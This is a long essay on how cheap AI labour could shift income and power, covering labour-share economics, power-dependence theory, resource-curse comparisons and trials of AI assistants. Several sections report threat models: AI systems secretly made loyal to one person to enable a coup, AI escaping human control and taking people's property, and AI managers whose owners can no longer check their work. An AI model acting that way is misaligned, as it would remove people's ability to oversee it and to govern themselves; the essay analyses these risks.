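Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who became far more productive with imported machines and methods. If robots did all the work, plentiful workers would no longer be a reason to build a factory in a poor country. If one country starts with a twentieth of another's capital per person, and both save at the same rate and earn the same return, the ratio stays at 20 to 1, though both could become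 much richer. Foreigners might also build robot factories in the poorer country, but they would own the profits.

### Would workers' share fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but objects to Trammell and Patel's jump from there to a share of 100%. Labour's share can reach zero in two ways. Either machines replace people perfectly at every task, or people keep some tasks but capital grows without limit until wages are tiny by comparison.

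Capital grows without limit only if another machine always earns enough to be worth buying. Albrecht estimates that savers need a return of 3–5% a year to compensate them for waiting, on top of what their machines lose in value. Fast progress makes that loss large, because next year's chips make this year's less valuable. He considers a loss of 30% a year plausible for advanced AI hardware, so each new machine would have to earn about 33% a year, however many already existed.

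In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls from 50% towards a floor of 25% as capital accumulates. If investors require a 33% return, they stop adding capital when the stock reaches nearly ten times its starting level. Capital then earns about 76% of income, and workers earn the rest. If investors require only 13%, they never stop adding capital, and workers' share approaches zero. Albrecht is therefore right that easy substitution alone doesn't determine whether workers' share approaches zero.

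Albrecht's 33% hurdle is less convincing as a permanent figure. Machines become obsolete quickly only while new ones keep improving, and better machines also give investors more reasons to buy. Albrecht acknowledges both effects and says the result depends on which is stronger. If progress ended, so would obsolescence, and on his own figures the hurdle would fall to about 8%, made up of about 5% for wear and the 3% return a patient saver requires.

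Albrecht also points out that capital would face diminishing returns if it still needed land or another fixed input. That could stop capital from growing, but it would not necessarily help workers. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a fixed input halted investment, and wages fell.

Whether capital receives 76% or 100% of income makes less difference to inequality than it might seem. Suppose capital receives 76%, people own all capital as unequally as Americans own public shares, and everyone earns the same wage. The wealthiest 1% would then receive about 41% of all income, and the poorer half about 13%. Using share ownership overstates the gap, because Americans own homes and other capital less unequally, but assuming equal wages understates it. Albrecht's distinction matters more for policy, because he argues that taxes on capital would reduce wages as long as workers earned a substantial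 part of income.

### Work that people want a person to do

Others doubt that machines could replace people at everything, however capable they become. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that communities form around what people create, which could give creators an income. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he accepts Trammell and Patel's logic but thinks people would still prefer human-made content and contact with other humans, even if AI could do every job. Thompson admits this might be wishful thinking.

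In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, predicts more broadly that AI will move workers into the "relational sector", where the value of work depends partly on a person doing it. One example is a café whose customers want a human barista. When machines made food and manufactured goods cheaper, people spent more on services, and 40% of the American workforce eventually left farming for other jobs. Imas expects the same process as AI makes other goods cheap.

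*What will remain for people to do* gives two more reasons paid work might survive. One is comparative advantage, which could keep people employed without guaranteeing them a large share of income. The other is the moral character of some tasks, which may limit what people hand over to machines.

In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel objected that money would leak out of the human economy. People would pay baristas and dancers, who would spend part of their wages on machine-made goods, and that money would not return to human workers. Saving makes the leak larger. Suppose machines make everything except relational services, and people devote 60% of their consumption to those services. If they consume half of all income and invest the rest in machines, wages are 30% of income. If they consume only a tenth, wages are 6%, even though the share of consumption spent on human services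 is the same.

Trammell examines the best case for human work in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He describes people's satisfaction, u, by the formula:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, K is the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people care far more about what machines make. But as K grows, additional machine-made goods become almost worthless to them. If L stays at 1, human services account for 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. A mild preference for human services can therefore give workers nearly all consumer spending.

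Trammell nevertheless thinks workers' share will probably fall, partly because many other things would stay scarce too, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. Governments and firms may also keep paying for more weapons, lawyers or advertising because their rivals do. In that case, their demand for machine-made goods would not level off, contrary to the formula's assumption.

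Time is another limit, because someone who watches a human performance can't spend the same hour on something else. If machines offered much better entertainment, many people would turn down the human performance even if it were free. Trammell compares this to travellers who prefer a driverless taxi and would not choose a human driver at any price.

His most important argument is that AI would invent new goods. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend almost everything on songs. Instead, inventors created cars and smartphones. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because the company could limit its own supply but could not stop rivals from inventing other drinks.

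Trammell also cites a study by Joachim Hubmer covering recent decades in the United States. Richer people spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive products, and machines became cheaper relative to consumer goods. Under Trammell's formula, both trends should have raised labour's share of income, but the share fell because firms found so many new uses for capital.

One weakness of the comparison with Coca-Cola is that a drink is a single product, whereas people, like machines, can invent new services, from yoga classes to live-streamed games. Past spending on nurses, teachers and hairdressers doesn't show whether customers would choose humans over machines, because no machine could do those jobs. Chess is a better test because machines play it far better than any human, yet Trammell notes that people spend more on watching humans play.

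Even so, only a few top players earn much from chess. If human work survived mostly in this form, labour could keep a noticeable share of income while most people earned very little of it. Imas says that economists lack the data to predict what consumers will want, and proposes that they work out which kinds of scarcity would lead to each outcome. They would need to know, for example, how much more people would pay for a human teacher when an equally good AI one costs almost nothing.

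### The American labour share in 2026

American workers' share of income has reached a record low by the most widely quoted measures. In businesses outside farming, which make up about three-quarters of the economy, it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That figure is preliminary and due to be revised on 8 December. The Bureau had earlier put the second quarter at 52.8%, and must since have revised that upwards, because otherwise 53.0% would not be the record. Small quarterly changes therefore mean little.

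| What workers receive a share of | Latest share, 2026 | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|
| Output of businesses outside farming | 53.0% (third quarter) | About 63% in the late twentieth century |
| All income, before depreciation and taxes | 49.6% (third quarter) | About 58% in 1970 |
| Income of corporations | 71.3% (first quarter) | 77.8% in early 2020; 79.1% in 1979 |
| Private income after depreciation and business taxes | 68.3% (second quarter) | About 69% in the late 1940s; 75% in the 1970s |

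The figure for all income comes from Hindustan Times, which reports that workers are on course in 2026 to receive less than half of it for the first time since 1929. The corporate figures are from the Economic Policy Institute, as reported in CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*.

The last row gives a less dramatic picture. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a Tax Foundation article by DiSalvo and York, points out that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of income goes to replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and about 10 cents goes to corporate, sales and other business taxes. None of this money reaches shareholders. If it is excluded, workers receive about the same share of the remaining income as in the late 1940s, though less than in the 1970s.

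Leaving out depreciation makes sense when measuring what people can spend. But a growing bill for replacing machines is one way automation could reduce workers' share of output, so neither measure is simply the correct one. In DiSalvo and York's own figures, capital's share of this narrower income has risen from about 13% in the late 1940s to 17% in 2000 and 22.6% now.

Business owners' earnings are hard to classify because they come from both work and investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the average employee's hourly pay for their work and counts the rest as income from capital. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method assigned less than a fifth of these earnings to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today.

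Tax rules have also lowered the measured labour share. Many doctors, lawyers and consultants own firms whose profits are taxed as personal income, so they can take part of their pay as profit. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared reports that Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to this relabelling.

Much of the decline came before today's AI systems. DiSalvo and York found that the largest recent jump in capital's share happened in 2020 and 2021. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) found that labour's share had fallen 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, in a pattern similar to those after earlier recessions. The decline came almost entirely from changes within industries rather than from a shift towards industries that employ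 few people.

Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed since then. Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that recent productivity gains came from a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment, not from AI. Loukas Karabarbounis of the University of Minnesota told Hindustan Times that AI could already be lowering labour's share even without destroying jobs, for example if computer science graduates found work but at lower salaries than before.

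AI may also lower labour's share of income, even if no machine replaces a worker, through rapid growth in the profits of companies that sell chips and computing. These companies can earn a lot with few employees. Alphabet earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many. Corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2% of American income in the third quarter, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Part of that is probably rent on chips that are scarce for now.

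The record low in labour's share is therefore weak evidence for Trammell and Patel, whose prediction concerns an economy in which machines can do nearly everything. A rebound wouldn't refute them either, because labour's share could rise for years while people were still needed for some essential tasks. The return on new investment would be a better guide. If firms kept adding machines for each worker and those machines kept earning as much as before, even after chip shortages had ended, falling returns would no longer be limiting capital's share of income as they did in the past.

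## When does control of a scarce input give power over people?

If only one workshop in Utrecht has a large enough grid connection, its owner can charge the founder a high rent. He can also insist that she hire his brother or stay out of a market he wants for himself. How much she will accept depends on her alternatives.

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory on this idea. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

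P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants something A can provide or withhold, and the harder it is for B to get it elsewhere. Emerson did not specify an exact formula. In his theory, power belongs to a relationship rather than a person. The workshop's owner has power over the founder but none over a baker who already has all the electricity she needs.

Dependence is usually mutual. If the workshop has stood empty for a year, the owner needs a tenant, and the founder can make demands too. When two people depend heavily on each other, each can get the other to do a great deal, even if neither dominates.

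Emerson identified four ways for the weaker side to improve its position. The founder could want the workshop less, perhaps by choosing a production method that uses less energy. She could find another building, or make the owner value her more as a tenant. Or she could agree with other possible tenants to refuse his terms. Cheap intelligence helps her redesign the factory and search for other sites. But it also helps the owner search for other tenants, and an agreement among tenants fails if he finds someone who hasn't joined it.

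A weaker party can also adapt instead of resisting. Emerson described how people change their values until a demand hurts less, which makes the relationship more stable but leaves them just as exposed to the next demand. A very unequal arrangement can therefore last a long time without open conflict.

### Control and income can have different owners

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, explained how owning assets leads to control over people. No contract can cover every situation, so somebody must decide what happens in the situations it leaves out. In their theory, an asset's owner decides, because the owner can exclude others from using it. Workers who need a machine will therefore try to please its owner.

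In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon, but only on a particular luxury yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, less than the 100 he would spend, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he can easily replace the skipper, so the chef bargains with the tycoon alone. An equal split then gives the chef 120, so he learns the cuisine.

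Hart and Moore distinguish control of an asset from a right to its profits. The two often go together, but Anthropic separated them in the share structure it disclosed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public:

| Share class | Main holders | Right to profits? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of votes on general shareholder matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of votes on the same matters |
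| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners | Yes | Almost none |
| E | Employees | No | Votes on a few matters |

The classes come from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and the percentages from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. There is only one Class F share, and a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it, so four people can control most shareholder decisions. Each founder also owns more than 240 million ordinary shares. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Keeping that pledge would not reduce their control, because the Class F share carries its votes regardless of how much of the company they own.

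The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace most of the directors who supervise him. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with overlapping three-year terms after most of the founders have left and their special share has gone. Such boards slow hostile takeovers. Anthropic argues that these arrangements let it put its public mission ahead of short-term profit. They also mean that investors could own most of a very valuable company and have little say in what it builds.

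The founders' control of Anthropic gives them power over outsiders only as far as those outsiders depend on the company. A customer who can switch to an equally good model loses little if Anthropic turns them away. Anthropic also depends on chip suppliers and, as the June export order showed, on officials.

### Why rulers might stop needing people

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, extends this reasoning to whole societies. Its argument has four steps:

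1. Governments and companies treat ordinary people well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI and robots will eventually do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply.
3. Wealth and military strength will then come from chips, energy, land and factories, and the people who control these will no longer need most other people.
4. They will therefore have less reason to pay for schools, wages or benefits, and everyone else will have less ability to make them.

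In Emerson's terms, a government gains power over its citizens if it no longer needs their work, and gains more if they depend on its payments to live.

*The Intelligence Curse* also argues that newcomers would find it harder to rise. Rich people today struggle to turn money into results because talent is rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. AI would remove this difficulty, it says, because anyone with enough computing power could run copies of the best AI researcher. Investors would not need human founders either, so the woman in Utrecht might get her permit and grid connection and still lose her backers. In its best case, everyone lives comfortably, but people's place in society depends on what their families owned before AI took over the work.

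This argument is about incentives, which governments don't always follow. According to the series, culture and institutions matter too, but states that ignore economic incentives eventually lose out to states that follow them. A country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might grow more slowly than a rival that did not. How much this matters depends on the size of the tax, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that a very small tax could support everybody in a sufficiently rich economy.

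### Did workers win the vote because others needed them?

The spread of democracy is the main historical evidence that people gain power when others need their labour. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the theory that a strong modern economy requires educated people with some freedom, who become powerful enough to demand democracy and then use it to demand a share of the income. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), the sociologists Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens emphasised the role of industrial workers, arguing that industrialisation brought them together in factories and towns, where they could organise.

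Belgium fits this theory well. In April 1893, its parliament rejected votes for all men, and workers began a general strike. Within a week, parliament had given every man at least one vote, with up to three for wealthier and better educated men. The strikers had power because mine and factory owners could not replace them all at once.

Other countries fit this pattern less well. Most American states gave nearly all white men the vote before they had much industry. Bismarck gave all men in northern Germany the vote in 1867, partly because he expected rural voters to be conservative. India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when most of its people were farmers.

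People whose labour was essential have also often had no power. Cotton planters in the American South needed enslaved workers, but violence and the law kept those workers from leaving or organising. Labour gives people power when they can withhold it together and survive while they do. AI would therefore take away leverage that many workers never managed to use, but that mattered a great deal in countries like Belgium.

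People may also keep rights after they lose the leverage that won them. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This example is only partly reassuring, because pensions also have the support of workers, who want them for their parents and expect to need them later. No country has tested whether voters can keep a government answerable to them when almost nobody works.

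### What oil states show

The resource curse is the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up poorer and worse governed than others. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* recounts that David Ricardo noticed something similar in 1817, when he wrote that Spain and Portugal owned the most productive gold and silver mines but were among the poorest countries in Europe. A government that lives on resource income, called a rentier state, has less need to make its citizens productive enough to tax.

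But rentier states differ greatly in how well their people live. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocratic ruler for decades, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

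Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. They argue that elites prefer to keep the money but share it when that threat is serious. A ruler who fears revolt depends on the population in Emerson's sense, because the ruler wants safety and the population can take it away.

Norway, whose oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen, shares its oil wealth for a different reason. It had been a stable democracy with capable, largely honest officials for decades before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already strongly democratic did not. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, considers the differences between resource-rich countries more interesting than the average effect of resources, since Norway and Botswana prospered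 while Nigeria and Venezuela did not.

Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse might exist only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource income helped them industrialise, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

*The Intelligence Curse* proposes using the sources of government revenue as a warning sign. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil and Norway about 30%, whereas the average rich country got 11.5% from all corporate taxes in 2022. It says the curse will be taking hold when typical government budgets look like those of resource states. But this test would also give a warning about a country that was becoming like Norway. The sources of revenue show how little a government needs its people's taxes, but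 how it treats its people also depends on what they can do to it.

Norway is encouraging evidence that a good democracy can survive an oil windfall, but much weaker evidence about full automation, because Norwegians still do the country's work, pay most of its taxes and serve in its army. The small Gulf monarchies are a closer comparison. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and foreigners do most of the work. The rulers give citizens well-paid public jobs and generous services, but citizens can't vote them out. This suggests that governments that don't need their citizens' labour may share a lot of money but very little power. The economy would stop without the foreign workers, but they have even fewer rights than citizens because employers can replace any one of them from abroad.

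*The Intelligence Curse* expects even this generosity to be fragile. A regime that bought off its population could later change its mind, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. The paper concludes that a country probably needs to be a democracy already to avoid the curse.

### Local knowledge in central hands

Power could also concentrate if people at the centre of an organisation no longer need the people at its edges. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among people who each understand a particular machine, customer or street. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI could weaken this obstacle by recording knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and by processing far more of it than any head office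 could. They use Hart and Moore's theory of ownership to explain why control might then move from local owners to the centre.

People with local knowledge can lose bargaining power when AI learns what they know. Suppose the yacht's chef has learned the cuisine, and he and the tycoon evenly split the 240 it is worth. An AI system then watches him work and learns to guide any cook through his recipes at an extra cost of 20. The tycoon can now get 220 without the chef, so they have only 20 left to bargain over. An even split gives the chef 10 instead of 120, even though he cooks as well as before.

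If the chef had expected this, he would not have spent 100 on learning, and the system would have had nothing to record. Owners who want new knowledge must therefore keep rewarding the people who produce it, at least until AI can produce it too. People can also mislead the centre. A factory manager who expects head office to take spare machines has a reason to report having none, as Soviet managers often did. Sensors and AI auditors would make such lies harder to sustain, but managers would still have a reason to lie.

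### Governments and armies staffed by machines

Officials can also defeat a coup by refusing to carry out orders. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Many civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike stopped the trams, electricity and water. Kapp gave up after four days, although he controlled the capital's streets.

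Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone who helped build the systems could secretly make them loyal to a different person. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

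Plotters are more likely to get everyone's cooperation when they need fewer accomplices. If each person independently has a 95% chance of cooperating, the chance that everyone cooperates is 0.6% for a plot that needs 100 people and 77% for one that needs five. Real soldiers watch what others do, so both loyalty and refusal spread, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who could refuse.

Machines could also make coups harder. *The Intelligence Curse* notes that software can restrict an AI army more strictly than custom and discipline restrict human soldiers. The software might, for example, block action inside the country unless several independent officials approved. The paper leaves open whether such limits would outweigh the danger that a coup would need fewer people. Much would depend on who could change the software and whether anyone else would notice.

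An older example in the series shows why an army's inputs matter as much as its weapons. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could afford bronze weapons and chariots dominated battlefields and governments. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. A robot army that needed advanced chips and large factories would be closer to the bronze case, though cheap drones might spread power more as iron did.

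### One country outgrowing the rest

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster. Under Trammell and Patel's assumptions, countries that save the same fraction of their income and earn the same return keep the same relative size. But if AI made growth speed up as an economy got larger, a small lead would widen. Tom Davidson has argued that one country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output this way.

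Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. Country A starts with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 10% a year, and country B starts with 80 and 8%. Output after t years is then 100/(1 − 0.1t) in A and 80/(1 − 0.08t) in B.

| Years | Output of A | Output of B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 500 | 222 | 2.3 |
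| 9 | 1,000 | 286 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 10,000 | 385 | 26 |

A's output becomes infinite after ten years, so the formula must fail before then. B is only about two and a half years behind. If A's growth stopped at an output of 10,000, B would reach the same level in year 12.4. A's lead would become permanent only if A used it to stop B or to take resources B needed to catch up.

B would also be better off if it could copy A's methods, because A's progress would then contribute to B's growth. If A needed minerals or chipmaking equipment that only B could supply, B could demand chips or technology in return. The danger is greatest if the leading country can keep its technology secret and produce everything it needs at home. Other governments might foresee this and act while they were still strong enough, which could start a war, a possibility the growth model leaves out.

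### Would ownership still count?

Most of these arguments assume that property rights will still be enforced. Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel's prediction of rising inequality requires people to remain the main owners of capital and others to respect their claims indefinitely, however large. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon and waving it at the sea. If AI systems much more capable than people also ran the police and the army, people could not enforce property law against them.

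Ben Thompson similarly writes in Stratechery that it would be odd for AI with such fantastic abilities to remain under human control and obey the property laws of 2025. He finds it more realistic that people would lose control of it. If AI instead brought abundance for everyone, he expects ideas about property to change considerably.

Some people propose letting AI systems own property, so that they too would lose something if the legal system collapsed. Mowshowitz doubts that this would protect human owners. He argues that AI systems would invest better than people and gradually acquire most of the capital. They could then agree to respect each other's property while taking what people had left. He notes that governments and majorities have often taken property from groups that were rich but weak.

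The monks of Abbot Samson's monastery at Bury St Edmunds, for example, had held their land for centuries under royal charters. The charters did not protect them from a king with an army, and in 1539 Henry VIII closed the monastery and took everything. He then sold much of the monastic land in England to nobles and gentry. His daughter Mary, who restored Catholicism in the 1550s, sympathised with the monks, but the new owners were so powerful that she and the pope had to let them remain the legal owners of the land.

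People who expect property rights to survive can point to those buyers. Powerful people want secure ownership for themselves, which is hard to provide if anybody can seize anything. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that if many companies and institutions had strong AI, no coalition might be strong enough to overthrow the government, just as none is today. Democratic rules would then continue, and voters could tax the very rich. He considers this fairly likely. Mowshowitz replies that an electorate with neither economic nor military strength is unlikely to hold real power. A stalemate among the powerful would give each of them a reason to keep the law, but not necessarily the parts that protect everyone else.

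People could also lose control without anyone breaking the law. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares people to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Factories and railways soon became more valuable than farms, and most of the profits went to newcomers. Readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. But a group can stay rich and still lose political control. Britain's House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, while many of its members kept their estates.

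The essay argues that even small losses would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. If they lose 1% of their share to independent AI systems in every round of investment, they have 37% of it left after 100 rounds. But this assumes that they never gain any of it back. If the AI systems also lost 1% of their share to the original owners in each round, each side would end up with half. And as long as the law allows only people and companies to own property, whatever the original owners lose must go to some other person or company.

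One reader replied that AI systems loyal to their owners would prevent the loss altogether, just as the aristocrats would have kept their position if a fixed fraction of all industrialists and engineers had worked only for them. This is a strong reply, but it assumes that developers can make very capable AI reliably loyal. Loyal AI would also preserve the existing distribution of wealth, including the position of people who own nothing.

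The essay's last concern is that managers often have more control than shareholders because they know far more about the company. AI managers would widen that gap. Hart and Moore's owner has power because he can exclude people from the asset, but he has to know when to exclude them. *Keeping capital is the challenge* warns that people could lose all control of their investments, even if AI never turns against them, because they might no longer have reliable information. An owner who can't tell whether an AI manager is doing a good job, and has nobody else to run the company, depends on the manager more than the manager depends on him.

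## Could cheap intelligence spread power more widely?

Cheap intelligence may make people dependent on whoever owns the machines, but it also gives them abilities they could not afford before. Some writers expect this to weaken the professions and institutions that now control expertise.

The technology writer Venkatesh Rao compares those institutions to the mercantilists, who shaped European economic policy before the Industrial Revolution and treated wealth as a fixed stock that countries had to fight over. In the essay *Cognitive Mercantilism*, Rao (2026) argues that many people now think of intelligence that way. Credentialed professionals guard it, governments and companies hoard clever people, and everyone else starts to look superfluous. He expects AI to undermine this system, as spinning machines and steam engines undermined mercantilism, because anyone with some wit could start a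 tiny business. AI agents, which may one day outnumber people, would also be customers.

In *التقدم المتواصل للرأسمالية المعرفية*, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, John Thornhill finds the theory appealing but open to criticism. The more conventional view is that AI is concentrating wealth and power in a few companies, and the American stock market has never been so highly valued or so concentrated. He also cites a paper by Alex Imas and two co-authors, who argue that people still lack the organisations they need to work well with AI agents.

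Rao's historical example shows that new machines can either spread power or concentrate it. The first spinning jennies fitted in a cottage, but Richard Arkwright's water frame needed a powered mill, and people who had spun at home lost their income to mill owners. AI agents are also doubtful as customers. They can't own money, so they spend what their owners give them, largely on computing.

### Advice that only the rich could buy

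Lawyers and doctors charge for their time, so rich people have always been able to buy more of it. Cheap AI advice narrows that difference. Loury (2026), in *How AI will change society*, applies the theory of substitutes and complements to human ability. If AI can replace human intelligence, being clever becomes less of an advantage and inequality may narrow, but if AI complements it, clever people will use AI to get further ahead.

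One reason to expect the second outcome is that people have to recognise good advice before they can use it. Rahim Hirji notes in an Observer opinion piece that a public database lists more than 1,700 court decisions involving citations made up by AI. In a survey covering 47 countries, almost two-thirds of people admitted relying on AI output without checking it. Clients of an expensive lawyer also pay her to take responsibility, because she signs the document and can lose her licence over it. Hirji expects influence to shift towards auditors, judges and others whose judgement people accept without checking.

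But this compares AI with a good lawyer, and many defendants in debt cases have no lawyer. Advice that is usually right would still help them a lot. A professional who only checks and signs what AI has drafted can also serve many more clients, as the physicians in Utah's prescription pilot do.

### Who gained in the experiments

Early experiments suggested that AI helps weaker workers most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals. Those who could use ChatGPT finished sooner and wrote better, and the weaker writers gained more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that they solved 15% more problems an hour on average with an AI assistant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a similar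 test with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group.

The support agents and consultants already had employers who supplied customers, equipment and a manager who decided what needed doing. These employers had also hired people with similar backgrounds, so the trials could not show whether AI helps people with little education catch up.

Cruces and colleagues tested this in late 2025 with 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Among participants without the assistant, the more educated scored 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than the less educated. The gap was 0.14 among those who could use it, about a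 quarter as large.

Everyone then answered further questions without AI. The less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, so they had apparently learned something. Still, the more educated users were again 0.20 standard deviations ahead. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even with little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard. This makes the results less encouraging, because an employer who can get the same reply directly from the AI has little reason to pay someone to pass it on.

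A trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, who ran farms, restaurants, clothes shops and internet cafés, found a very different pattern. Half received a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp and half received written business guides, according to Columbia Business School. Over about two and a half months, the assistant had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. The published study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

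| Trial | Weaker participants | Stronger participants | What participants already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 30–34% more problems solved per hour | Little change | A job, customers and the employer's systems |
| Consulting | About 43% better | About 17% better | A job and a set task |
| Argentina | 1.24 standard deviations better | 0.83 standard deviations better | A set task and all the information it required |
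| Kenya | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps over 15% better | A business, with whatever money and customers it had |

Both groups of Kenyan owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Owners of weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which cost them money without solving the underlying problem. David Holtz, one of the researchers, concludes that people need expertise to complement AI. Owners who were already doing well probably also had better locations, more stock and more savings, so the others may have lacked more than judgement.

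Holtz is nevertheless optimistic. The assistant cost only a few dollars per participant, and he thinks a few changes, such as adding human coaches, could make it useful to nearly everyone. A newer AI system might also ask about a shop's finances before recommending a price cut.

In these four trials, AI narrowed gaps when someone else set the task and supplied what it required, and widened them when people had to decide what to do. Other studies fit this pattern less well. Daniotti and colleagues studied more than 160,000 software developers and found gains mainly among the experienced ones. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on an online shopping platform and finds little evidence that large and small sellers gained differently. The platform ran the AI tools itself, so sellers did not have to judge any advice.

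### Talented children without rich parents

Gifted children from poor families show what ability achieves when other inputs are missing. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent and tax records for 1.2 million inventors and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

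Differences in ability explain only part of this. Maths scores at about age eight account for less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from high-income and low-income families, according to PBS. Poor children who scored in the top 5% were no more likely to become inventors than affluent children with below-average scores, according to Opportunity Insights. Poor children also fell behind as they grew older, and test scores explained half of the gap by about age 13.

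At the colleges that produce the most inventors, such as MIT, students from poor and rich families go on to patent at similar rates. The researchers therefore doubt that a lack of money in childhood explains the gap, and they emphasise exposure to innovation instead (NBER Digest, 2018). Children who grew up among inventors were more likely to become inventors, usually in the same field, and girls were influenced by the women inventors around them. The comparison within colleges is weaker evidence about money, because a poor student who gets into MIT has already overcome most of the obstacles.

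Talent also goes unused in low-income countries. *Invisible Geniuses* followed teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers than equally talented competitors from rich countries, and their work received 56% fewer citations. Mathematics needs little equipment, so the gap is presumably due to a lack of university places, mentors and paid research jobs.

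AI can give such children an excellent tutor, which may stop them falling behind at school. It is less likely to replace a neighbour who shows a child her laboratory and later recommends the child for a job. AI also competes with these children, because if anyone can buy mathematical ability by the hour, a gifted child from a poor family loses some of her only advantage.

### Small firms and large staffs

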